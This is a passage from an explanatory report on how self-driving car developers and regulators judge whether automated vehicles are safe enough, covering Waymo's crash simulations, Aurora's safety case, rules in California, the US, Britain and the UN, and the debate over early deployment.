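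The researchers also ran a few tests on the real track. They sent a dummy car and a dummy child, both on low robotic platforms, into the path of a Tesla Model 3 running Full Self-Driving. The Tesla passed all ten cases, which rules out only a failure rate above about 26% in cases like these.

The competency test requires no help from the manufacturer, so it is useful to a regulator or a consumer group. The crash-rate test is harder to run independently. Autoware's code is public, but outsiders would need a company's cooperation to run its software in their simulator or feed virtual traffic into its car.

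### Waymo's reconstructions of fatal crashes

*Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) started with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. Waymo was already running driverless taxis there. An outside engineering firm reconstructed 91 of the crashes from police reports, photographs and other records, without knowing why Waymo wanted the reconstructions.

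Waymo then replaced one driver at a time with its own software. The researchers timed the Waymo car's approach so that the two vehicles would collide if neither reacted. Otherwise, a car that kept to the speed limit might have arrived too late to be in the crash. They started the simulation well before the collision point and let the software drive. The other road user didn't react, which made the test harder. The researchers ran each simulation five times and kept the worst result.

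They excluded crashes on roads with speed limits above 45 mph, and they didn't replace motorcyclists or the drivers of heavy vehicles. This left 72 crashes and 91 simulations. In 52 of these, Waymo's car replaced the driver whose unexpected action had started the crash, and it avoided all 52 collisions by stopping at red lights, waiting for a gap in traffic and staying in its lane. The result shows that many fatal crashes would not happen if drivers did these things, but it can't show what new kinds of crash the software might cause, since every crash in the sample began with a human mistake.

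In the other 39 simulations, the car had to respond to someone else's mistake. It avoided 32 of the collisions, 20 of them without braking hard or swerving. In three, another vehicle hit it from behind, as in the original crash. In the remaining four, someone turned left in front of the car, and it crashed at speeds 8 to 26 mph lower than the human driver had in the original collision.

Many of the original drivers were drunk or distracted, so beating them is a low standard. In a follow-up, *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues compared the car with a model of a sober driver who is always looking at the danger. Waymo calls the model NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". The model's reaction time, which Waymo fitted to recordings of real drivers, depends on how quickly evidence of danger builds up. Once the model reacts, its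 deceleration rises steadily to 8.3 metres per second squared in a little over a quarter of a second. It can also swerve.

Sixteen of the simulations required hard braking or swerving. Waymo's car avoided 12 of the collisions, and the model avoided ten. A difference of two is too small to prove much, but Waymo's car had a lower estimated risk of serious injury in every case where either crashed, mainly because it reacted sooner. In three of its six collisions, the model hadn't begun to brake or swerve before impact.

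The model starts driving only when danger appears in each simulation. Until then, it has the same speed and position as Waymo's car, because the researchers wanted to compare only emergency reactions. In one simulation, the original driver had been travelling just below the speed limit, while Waymo's car drove at the limit. The model therefore started at the higher speed and hit the other vehicle slightly harder than the original driver had.

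Waymo also uses a model like this to judge new software. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes more than 13,000 scenarios for San Francisco and Phoenix, 48% of them with a pedestrian or cyclist. One new release had more simulated collisions because it slowed down where the previous one would have passed. But its results relative to the model looked little worse, because the change also affected when the model started its emergency manoeuvre. A comparison like this can hide a problem in how the car drives before an emergency.

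### The Santa Monica collision

The same issue arises with the Santa Monica collision of January 2026, in which a Waymo braked from about 17 mph and hit a girl at under 6 mph. Waymo used a peer-reviewed model to estimate that a "fully attentive" human driver would have hit her at 14 mph, according to its statement in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026). An impact at 14 mph has more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph.

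That description fits the model from the Chandler study. If Waymo used the same braking figures, a car slowing from 17 to 14 mph would travel about 2.1 metres, and one slowing from 17 to 6 mph would travel about 4.1 metres. A car moving at 17 mph covers the 2-metre difference in about a quarter of a second. The two impact speeds would therefore roughly fit a Waymo car that braked as hard as the model but started a quarter of a second earlier. That is plausible, since the car's advantage in Chandler also came mainly from reacting sooner.

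But the comparison assumes that the human driver was also doing 17 mph. An attentive driver might have noticed the children and double-parked cars and slowed to 10 mph. At that speed, the model's braking stops a car in about 1.8 metres. The model had 2.1 metres left when it started braking from 17 mph, and a slower car would have had more. So neither a driver with the model's reactions nor the Waymo would have hit the girl if they had been doing 10 mph when she appeared.

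Many human drivers would have been going faster than 17 mph or looking elsewhere, and might have hurt her badly. Waymo's comparison supports its claim that the car reacted well, but it doesn't show whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time, which is what NHTSA is investigating (quoted in The Washington Times, 2026). Scanlon and colleagues say the model doesn't cover how a driver should deal with blocked views.

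The modelled speed also depends on when the girl became visible. Waymo said she came from behind a tall SUV. According to the NTSB's preliminary findings, summarised in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), she got out of the last of five cars queuing at a junction and crossed quickly between it and the car ahead. Investigators have video from the school and the Waymo, so they may be able to establish how much warning the Waymo had.

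### What simulators leave out

A simulated car can meet only what a person or program has put into the simulation. In San Francisco in late 2025, a cat called KitKat sat under a stopped Waymo for several seconds while a woman crouched beside the car and tried to coax the cat out. The car then drove off and killed the cat. A simulator could have revealed that failure only if it included animals that crawl under cars. The Chandler reconstructions usually included only the vehicles in the crash, because the police hadn't recorded other traffic, so a van that had blocked a driver's view would be missing.

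The Michigan researchers left out perception and gave Autoware the exact position of every object. They did the same when they drove a real car fitted with Autoware around the track among virtual vehicles. Their tests could not have revealed a fault like the one in Uber's car, which kept losing track of a pedestrian as it reclassified her. Waymo's simulator does imitate the sensors, including their range, delays and blind spots. But the Chandler study used the sensors' average performance, and a real crash may happen when they are performing badly.

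Other people's reactions are also hard to simulate. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) compares simulated crashes with real ones. Real drivers usually brake harder and harder as a collision approaches, but in two earlier crash generators, Strive and LD-Scene, the other driver mostly kept accelerating. A self-driving car tested against such drivers may learn or demonstrate the wrong way to avoid a crash. The paper presents a new generator, CrashSim, in which drivers notice the danger and brake much as people do.

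Recordings from the road help fill these gaps. The Michigan group used 11,701 recorded cut-ins to decide which speeds and distances to test. Waymo draws many of its scenarios from its own driving. It also replays moments when a safety driver took over, and checks whether its scenarios include the collisions that appear in those replays.

A newer approach is to train a world model, a neural network that learns from recordings to generate what the car's sensors would pick up next. Unlike a recording, the generated scene can change in response to what the car does. Liu and colleagues think such models could improve simulated sensor data and the simulated behaviour of other road users, and mention Cosmos, a model from the chip company Nvidia. But the curse of rarity applies here too. A network that has seen very few crashes may generate one that looks convincing but in which people move in ways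 they never would. If a company trains its world model and its driving software on the same recordings, both may also lack the same rare objects.

### How well do simulations predict what happens on the road?

The Michigan simulator produces a human crash rate of 2.93 per million miles, almost the same as the real rate of 3.00. Simulated drivers crash because they sometimes overlook a nearby vehicle. The close match is weaker evidence of realism than it seems, because the researchers adjusted how often these drivers make different errors until the mix of crashes matched real statistics. A simulator tuned to reproduce crashes between human drivers could still be wrong about how people behave around a driverless car. On the track, Autoware crashed in similar ways to the simulation, but the researchers give no crash rate for those laps.

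Waymo's later road record provides a rough check on the Chandler study. In the simulations, Waymo's car avoided most crashes at intersections but could not avoid being hit from behind. Its injury crashes on the road follow the same pattern, with few at intersections and a large share of rear-end collisions. But the study covered fatal crashes, and the rear-end result was predictable without a simulator because a car waiting at a red light can't avoid being hit from behind.

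Simulation did much less to predict Waymo's own mistakes. By 2021, Waymo was already simulating its software over billions of miles, but its cars later passed stopped school buses, entered closed freeway lanes and drove into a flood. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) said that neither simulation nor real driving was enough on its own to decide whether a car was ready.

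Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, argue more broadly about the limits of testing cars in difficult situations that engineers choose instead of waiting for them to occur. Passing 13,000 of these scenarios doesn't show how often a car will crash, or when the engineers have tested enough. To calculate a crash rate, they need to multiply the failure rate in each type of scenario by that type's share of real driving, then add up the results. For example, if a car fails in 1% of scenarios of a type that makes up one in 10,000 scenarios in real driving, that type accounts for one failure per million scenarios.

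Testing in difficult scenarios doesn't always find the faults that matter most either. Zhao and colleagues cite an old study of large IBM programs where more than 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing 1,000 such faults would prevent as many failures as fixing one that causes a failure every five years.

Testing every type of scenario equally is better than random driving at finding some faults and worse at finding others. Suppose engineers divide 10,000 tests equally among 100 types of scenario, and the car has one fault, which makes it fail in 1% of scenarios of a single type. Each type gets 100 tests, so the engineers have a 63% chance of finding the fault. If that type makes up one in 10,000 scenarios on the road, 10,000 random road scenarios would have only a 1% chance of revealing the fault. But if it makes up a fifth of them, random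 driving would almost certainly reveal the fault, and the equally divided tests would still miss it more than a third of the time.

Zhao and colleagues also propose a way to check a simulator against the road. In their invented example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios, or 3.4%, and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones, or 2.25%. The testers want 95% confidence that the two estimates differ by less than two percentage points, but these results give only 83%. Doubling the number of simulated scenarios raises that to 91%. The testers then improve the simulator, which now gives an estimate of 2.9% and narrowly meets the 95% requirement.

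Next they run 50,000 scenarios in the improved simulator and get a near-miss rate of 2.83%, with a confidence interval of about 2.7% to 3.0%. That interval applies only to the simulator. The 500 road scenarios are consistent with a near-miss rate anywhere from about 2% to 5%, and more simulation can't narrow that range. Even if the two rates matched, the near misses could have different causes in the simulator and on the road.

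Near misses are common enough for this kind of check, but crashes are usually too rare. If a car crashed in one scenario in a million, 500 road scenarios would almost certainly contain no crashes, so a simulator in which the car never crashed would appear to match them perfectly.

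## What developers and regulators accept as enough evidence

Test miles and simulation can't prove that a new driverless car is safe enough before it goes into service, but someone still has to decide whether to let it drive. Companies increasingly base that decision on a safety case, which California and the United Nations' forum for vehicle rules now require.

### One branch of a safety case

To build a safety case, a developer starts with a claim about the whole system and divides it into smaller claims until it can support each with evidence. Aurora, an American developer of driverless trucks, publishes the framework for its safety case. The version from Aurora (2023) starts with the claim that the company's vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five claims support it: the vehicles drive proficiently, they stay safe when something breaks, they cope with misuse and unavoidable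 events, the company fixes the safety problems it finds, and the company is trustworthy.

The claim about fixing problems includes a narrower claim that Aurora measures and analyses safety performance indicators and uses them to monitor safety. Aurora gives test results, peer reviews, audits and assessments as examples of evidence for a claim. According to Aurora's *Getting Ready for Driverless Operations*, a team first writes down what would satisfy the claim. Other teams then submit evidence, and the employees who lead the safety case can demand more before they close the claim.

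Suppose one indicator is how often a truck follows another vehicle too closely. The team might decide that the claim needs a set limit, automatic measurement on every trip, and an investigation within a week whenever a truck exceeds the limit. The evidence would be the measurements, the investigation files and an audit of 40 of the files. If the auditor found three alarms that nobody had investigated, the claim would stay open, and Aurora couldn't use it to support the claim above.

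A safety case can also fail because a claim is missing. One for Cruise's cars could have included hundreds of well-supported claims but not the claim that a car that hits someone will stay stopped until it is clear that nobody is underneath.

UL 4600, a standard for evaluating safety cases, helps writers find such gaps by listing topics they should consider. It first appeared in 2020, and its third edition added trucks (UL Standards & Engagement, *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, 2023). Underwriters Laboratories quotes Koopman, who led its development, as calling it a set of requirements and lessons learned that informs what goes into a safety case. It doesn't prescribe particular technologies, and companies can use their own staff and independent assessors to check that they meet it. Even a case that meets every requirement may be incomplete. An extract published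 by GlobalSpec describes the requirements as necessary but "possibly not sufficient".

### How Waymo approves a release

In *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025), Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues at Waymo list 12 criteria the company uses to decide whether new software is ready. The table shows the six that draw most directly on road driving.

| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
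| Predicted collision risk | Collisions per million miles at each level of severity, compared with human drivers |
| Impeded progress | How often and for how long cars stop improperly, get stranded or slow down |
| Rules of the road | Violations per mile, or the success rate per encounter, for the rules Waymo gives priority |
| Vulnerable road users | Notable events involving pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
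| High severity | Performance in situations likely to cause serious injury, and how often new ones turn up |
| Field safety | New problems in service, some of which may require Waymo to suspend it |

The other six cover hazard analysis, cybersecurity, tests of written requirements, simulated emergencies, the worst plausible result of each software bug, and the tracking of unresolved risks.

Waymo predicts collisions using real collisions and simulations of what would have happened in near misses. It also uses miles from earlier releases if it judges that those releases' behaviour is still relevant. That judgement serves the same purpose as the assessor's confidence that an update is no worse than the last version.

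The staff responsible for each method write a report on the new release. A committee of senior leaders uses these reports to make a recommendation, and Waymo's Safety Board makes the decision. The board can approve a release with limits, for example by excluding dense fog, capping the fleet's total miles, giving more of those miles to some cities than others, or installing the software on a few cars first. No criterion automatically outranks the rest, though Favarò and colleagues say that a single event has blocked a deployment.

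Waymo uses its safety case to argue that this whole process is sound. The team that writes it is separate from the people who run the tests, and another reviewer checks for bias, but all of them work for Waymo. Favarò and colleagues leave out the numerical targets, saying that industry and regulators should first agree on what to measure. Outsiders can therefore see what Waymo looks at but not what result would make it reject a release.

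The review process can miss faults. Favarò and colleagues described it in May 2025, and in August Waymo released the software that led to its school-bus recall. If the release went through the process, the tests for obeying traffic rules either included too few stopped school buses to reveal the fault or didn't measure the right behaviour.

### How Aurora removed the driver

Aurora writes a separate safety case for each type of operation. Aurora (2022) counted about 200 claims in the safety case for trucks with a human operator and almost 500 in the one for trucks without. Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) explains that the driverless case replaces claims about hiring and training operators with claims about driverless operation.

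By the end of October 2024, Aurora had completed 97% of the safety case for its first driverless route, between Dallas and Houston. That figure doesn't measure risk, because the remaining 3% could include the most dangerous problem.

Road miles are one kind of evidence in the case, alongside simulation and engineering analysis. Aurora's trucks had driven three million miles with an operator aboard, according to Truckers News' *Aurora Innovation's driverless truck hits the highways of Texas*. That is about 1% of the 275 million miles RAND calculated would be needed to assess the death rate, so Aurora couldn't have based its decision to go driverless on a measured death rate. The company also simulated fatal crashes on the route's main highway, replacing the driver who had started each one with its software, and none of the crashes happened in the simulation. As with Waymo's Chandler study,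 this result gives little information about mistakes the software might make.

A board of Aurora's senior leaders can approve a safety case, attach conditions or postpone the operation. The chief executive, Chris Urmson, is the accountable executive for a launch. When Aurora began regular driverless deliveries in spring 2025, its trucks had covered just over 1,200 miles without a driver, according to Truck News' *Aurora's driverless trucks begin customer deliveries in Texas*.

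Aurora's approval didn't satisfy the truck maker Paccar, which, according to Trucking Dive, asked for an observer on board because it was concerned about prototype parts. By October 2026, Aurora was hauling freight with nobody behind the wheel and expected to have 200 driverless trucks by the end of the year.

The engineering firm Edge Case spent three months reviewing the structure of Aurora's safety case and a sample of the evidence. It compared them with UL 4600 and other guidance and found the case well structured and in line with industry practice, according to Truck News' *Third-party audit endorses Aurora's autonomous trucking safety case*. Urmson sits on Edge Case's board, although Aurora says he had no part in selecting the project or influencing the findings. The review is stronger evidence that Aurora's argument is well made than that its trucks are safe, because there could be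 a fault in the evidence Edge Case didn't sample.

### The rules in December 2026

| Rules | Before driverless service | Afterwards | Minimum mileage |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: approved April 2026, with some parts phased in | State permits for each stage, and a safety case | Reports of collisions, system failures, immobilised vehicles, hard braking and miles driven | 50,000 with a safety driver, then 50,000 without; for heavy trucks, 500,000 at each stage |
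| US federal law: in force | The maker certifies that the vehicle meets federal standards; no approval of the driving software | Crash reports, and recalls of vehicles with safety defects | None |
| Britain: Act passed in May 2024, safety principles still in draft in June 2026 | Government authorisation that the vehicle can drive itself safely and legally | Monitoring by the government, with a public report every year | None |
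| UN Regulation 185: adopted June 2026, expected in force in early 2027 | Approval based on the company's safety management, tests and a safety case | Monitoring in service and reports of safety incidents | None |

California's 50,000-mile minimum is far too low to be a safety test. Over that distance, human drivers would average about 0.04 reported injuries at the national rate RAND used. A car with ten times that rate would still have a 68% chance of finishing without a reported injury. The requirement does ensure that a company has some experience at each stage.

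The minimum for trucks is higher. Aurora started its Texas service after about 1,200 driverless miles, while California requires 500,000 before a company can offer a commercial service. According to Covington, at least 200,000 of the million test miles for heavy trucks must be in California. A company must also have its permit modified for seven kinds of change, including a change to the days of operation, and this can mean more test miles.

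The California DMV can now restrict a fleet's size, location or speed, or the weather it drives in, instead of suspending the whole service. Police can send a company a notice when its car breaks a traffic law, so the state can learn of violations that cause no crash. Compulsory mileage reports will also make it possible to calculate rates for companies that don't publish their miles.

A robotaxi company also needs approval from the state's Public Utilities Commission. After the DMV approved a larger operating area for Waymo in November 2025, Waymo had to submit an updated passenger safety plan to the commission, as its *Advice Letter 0004* shows.

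**US federal law.** NHTSA doesn't approve driving software in advance. Its main power is to order a recall once vehicles are on the road, if it finds a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety. It encourages but doesn't require developers to publish a safety self-assessment on 12 topics. In January 2025, it proposed a voluntary national review programme called AV STEP.

When a truck stops on the shoulder, its driver has to put out warning triangles. A truck with nobody aboard can't do this, so driverless trucks needed federal permission to use flashing beacons on the cab instead. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) gave it in 2026, although the Truck Safety Coalition, a campaign group, had told the agency that doing so would be "regulatory malpractice". Land Line's *Aurora ramping up its driverless truck production* reports that Aurora had to show that the beacons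 would probably be at least as safe as triangles. No federal agency had to make a similar finding about the software that drives the truck.

**Britain.** The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles that aim to ensure self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and that their use makes British roads safer overall. The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on ten draft principles, proposes "careful and competent" as the minimum standard. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*.

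The British government decided against a numerical safety target because the first fleets will be too small to show whether they have met it. Britain has about five road deaths per billion miles, less than half the American rate, so a fleet there would have to drive about 600 million miles without a death to pass RAND's test. Crash statistics would also arrive too late to help decide whether to authorise a vehicle.

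UK officials plan to judge behaviour, such as how a car controls its speed, anticipates hazards and treats other road users. The government expects cars that behave like careful drivers to be, as a group, as safe as those drivers. That inference is weaker for software than for people. A person who passes a driving test probably understands why a stopped school bus matters, but software can stop correctly for a thousand buses and then drive past the next one. Annual monitoring will have to catch faults too rare to show up in the behavioural tests.

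The UN's vehicle forum adopted its regulation on automated driving systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). In countries that apply it, an approval authority will examine the company's safety management, tests and safety case. The system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Meeting notes published by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, describe a draft that relied more on the safety case and later monitoring than on pass/fail tests. Approval will therefore depend heavily on the skill of the people who review the safety case. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement from the FIA, the international motoring federation, describes the rules as the beginning of a framework and not the final validation of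 the technology.

The forum also adopted a companion Global Technical Regulation under a separate agreement to which the United States belongs. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says the regulation emphasises the safety case and doesn't set a single performance measure. The regulation binds companies in the United States only if the government writes it into American law.

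### Four definitions of safe enough

These rules reflect different ideas of how safe a self-driving car should be: it should cause less harm than the average driver, match a careful driver, pose no unreasonable risk, or leave no group of road users worse off.

Suppose a city records these serious injuries per billion miles, and a robotaxi company somehow knows its own rate exactly.

| People seriously injured | Average drivers | Careful drivers | Robotaxis |
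|---|---|---|---|
| In vehicles | 80 | 40 | 30 |
| On foot or on bicycles | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 60 |

The robotaxis injure 40% fewer people than average drivers do but 20% more than careful drivers do, so they pass the first test and fail the second. Injuries to pedestrians and cyclists rise by half.

Whether the risk is unreasonable depends on more than these totals. Suppose five of the 30 injuries to people outside vehicles happen because the software sometimes fails to detect people in wheelchairs at night, and the company knows this and could fix it in a week. A regulator could reasonably order a recall even though the fleet is much safer than average drivers.

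*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) calls the first standard a "positive risk balance", meaning that using the system reduces risk on average. Whether it does also depends on how people weigh different harms. The framework's invented baseline for driving in traffic jams is 750 slight injuries, 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths per billion hours. A system that halved both kinds of injury but caused 12 deaths would result in 445 fewer injuries and two more deaths over the same number of hours.

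*A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) finds that an earlier UN regulation and the European Union's rules both define safety in terms of unreasonable risk, with human driving as the baseline. It adds that both leave unclear how a developer should deal with concerns that overall accident statistics don't capture.

Britain's draft combines several of these standards. Besides the careful-driver standard, it includes an instruction for developers to avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk" to any group. This is weaker than a rule that no group may be worse off, because it could allow a small increase in risk. In the example, a rise from 20 to 30 injuries among people outside vehicles would probably violate the instruction, but a rise from 20 to 21 might not.

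The draft also says that self-driving cars should be compared with sober, attentive human drivers who drive in similar places and obey traffic rules. Waymo's published crash benchmark wouldn't qualify, because it describes average American drivers. Waymo's simulated attentive driver is closer to the draft's standard, but it covers only emergency reactions.

It is harder to test whether a car meets the stricter standards. Nobody has a reliable crash rate for careful drivers. Checking each group separately takes more driving. If a group suffers a twentieth of all injuries, measuring its injury rate as precisely as the overall rate takes 20 times as many miles.

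### The case for early deployment

RAND's *The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) modelled what happens if a country allows self-driving cars when they are 10% safer than the average driver, instead of waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. The scenarios varied in assumptions such as how quickly people adopt the cars and how quickly the cars improve. In the long term, waiting saved no lives in any scenario, and in some it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

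Suppose 40,000 people a year die on a country's roads, and self-driving cars could take over a tenth of the driving. If those cars were 10% safer than human drivers, they would save about 400 lives a year. Waiting five years for cars that are 90% safer would mean about 2,000 deaths that the earlier cars could have prevented. Early deployment would save more lives if experience on the road helped engineers build the 90% safer cars sooner, since each year gained would save another 3,200.

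Early deployment could lead to more deaths than waiting for better cars if early crashes turned the public against the technology. The better cars would save 3,600 lives a year, so a scandal that delayed them by one year could lead to more deaths than five years of early deployment had prevented. Cruise's collapse makes this a realistic concern, though Waymo kept expanding after it.

A regulator would also struggle to tell when a car is 10% safer. By the formula in RAND's 2016 report, which Kalra co-wrote, showing a 10% reduction in deaths would take about 51 billion miles, and showing the same reduction in injuries would take about 720 million. A rule that allowed cars once they were 10% safer would therefore have to rely on weaker evidence, and some of the cars it admitted could be more dangerous than human drivers. Supporters of early deployment can answer that a company could start with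 a small fleet rather than a tenth of the country's driving, which would limit the harm if the safety estimate is wrong and provide data to correct it.

Koopman has a different objection, which applies even if the average is known exactly. A good average can hide a transfer of risk from one group to another, as in the robotaxi example. It can also become an excuse for careless driving. If a person runs a red light and kills someone, a court doesn't acquit them because they usually drive well. Koopman and the law professor William Widen argue that a computer driver should owe other people the same duty of care as a human driver does.

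Favarò and colleagues reply that developers don't have to choose between good overall statistics and proper behaviour in each event, and Waymo's criteria include both. That answers the objection in principle, but Waymo doesn't publish its targets, so outsiders can't tell how much bad behaviour in one situation it would accept in exchange for a low crash rate. Supporters of early deployment could add that a strict rule also harms people, because drunk drivers can kill people while a safer car waits for approval.

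Koopman supports safety cases but doesn't support letting companies be the only judges of their own. The company chooses the claims, gathers the evidence and decides when it is sufficient, and it earns money if it decides that it is. Independent assessors have less reason to overlook a gap. Developers can reply that their own engineers understand the system best, and that separate internal teams and audits like Edge Case's reduce the conflict of interest.

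Those audits are still far from routine testing by outsiders. Liu and colleagues write that there is no systematic third-party testing programme for self-driving cars, and that outsiders mostly can't get details of companies' own test methods. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) says the state's DMV can consult outside experts when it reviews a safety case, which may help a little. But companies have to submit only a "comprehensive description" of the safety case with their applications, so those experts may not see the test results behind it.
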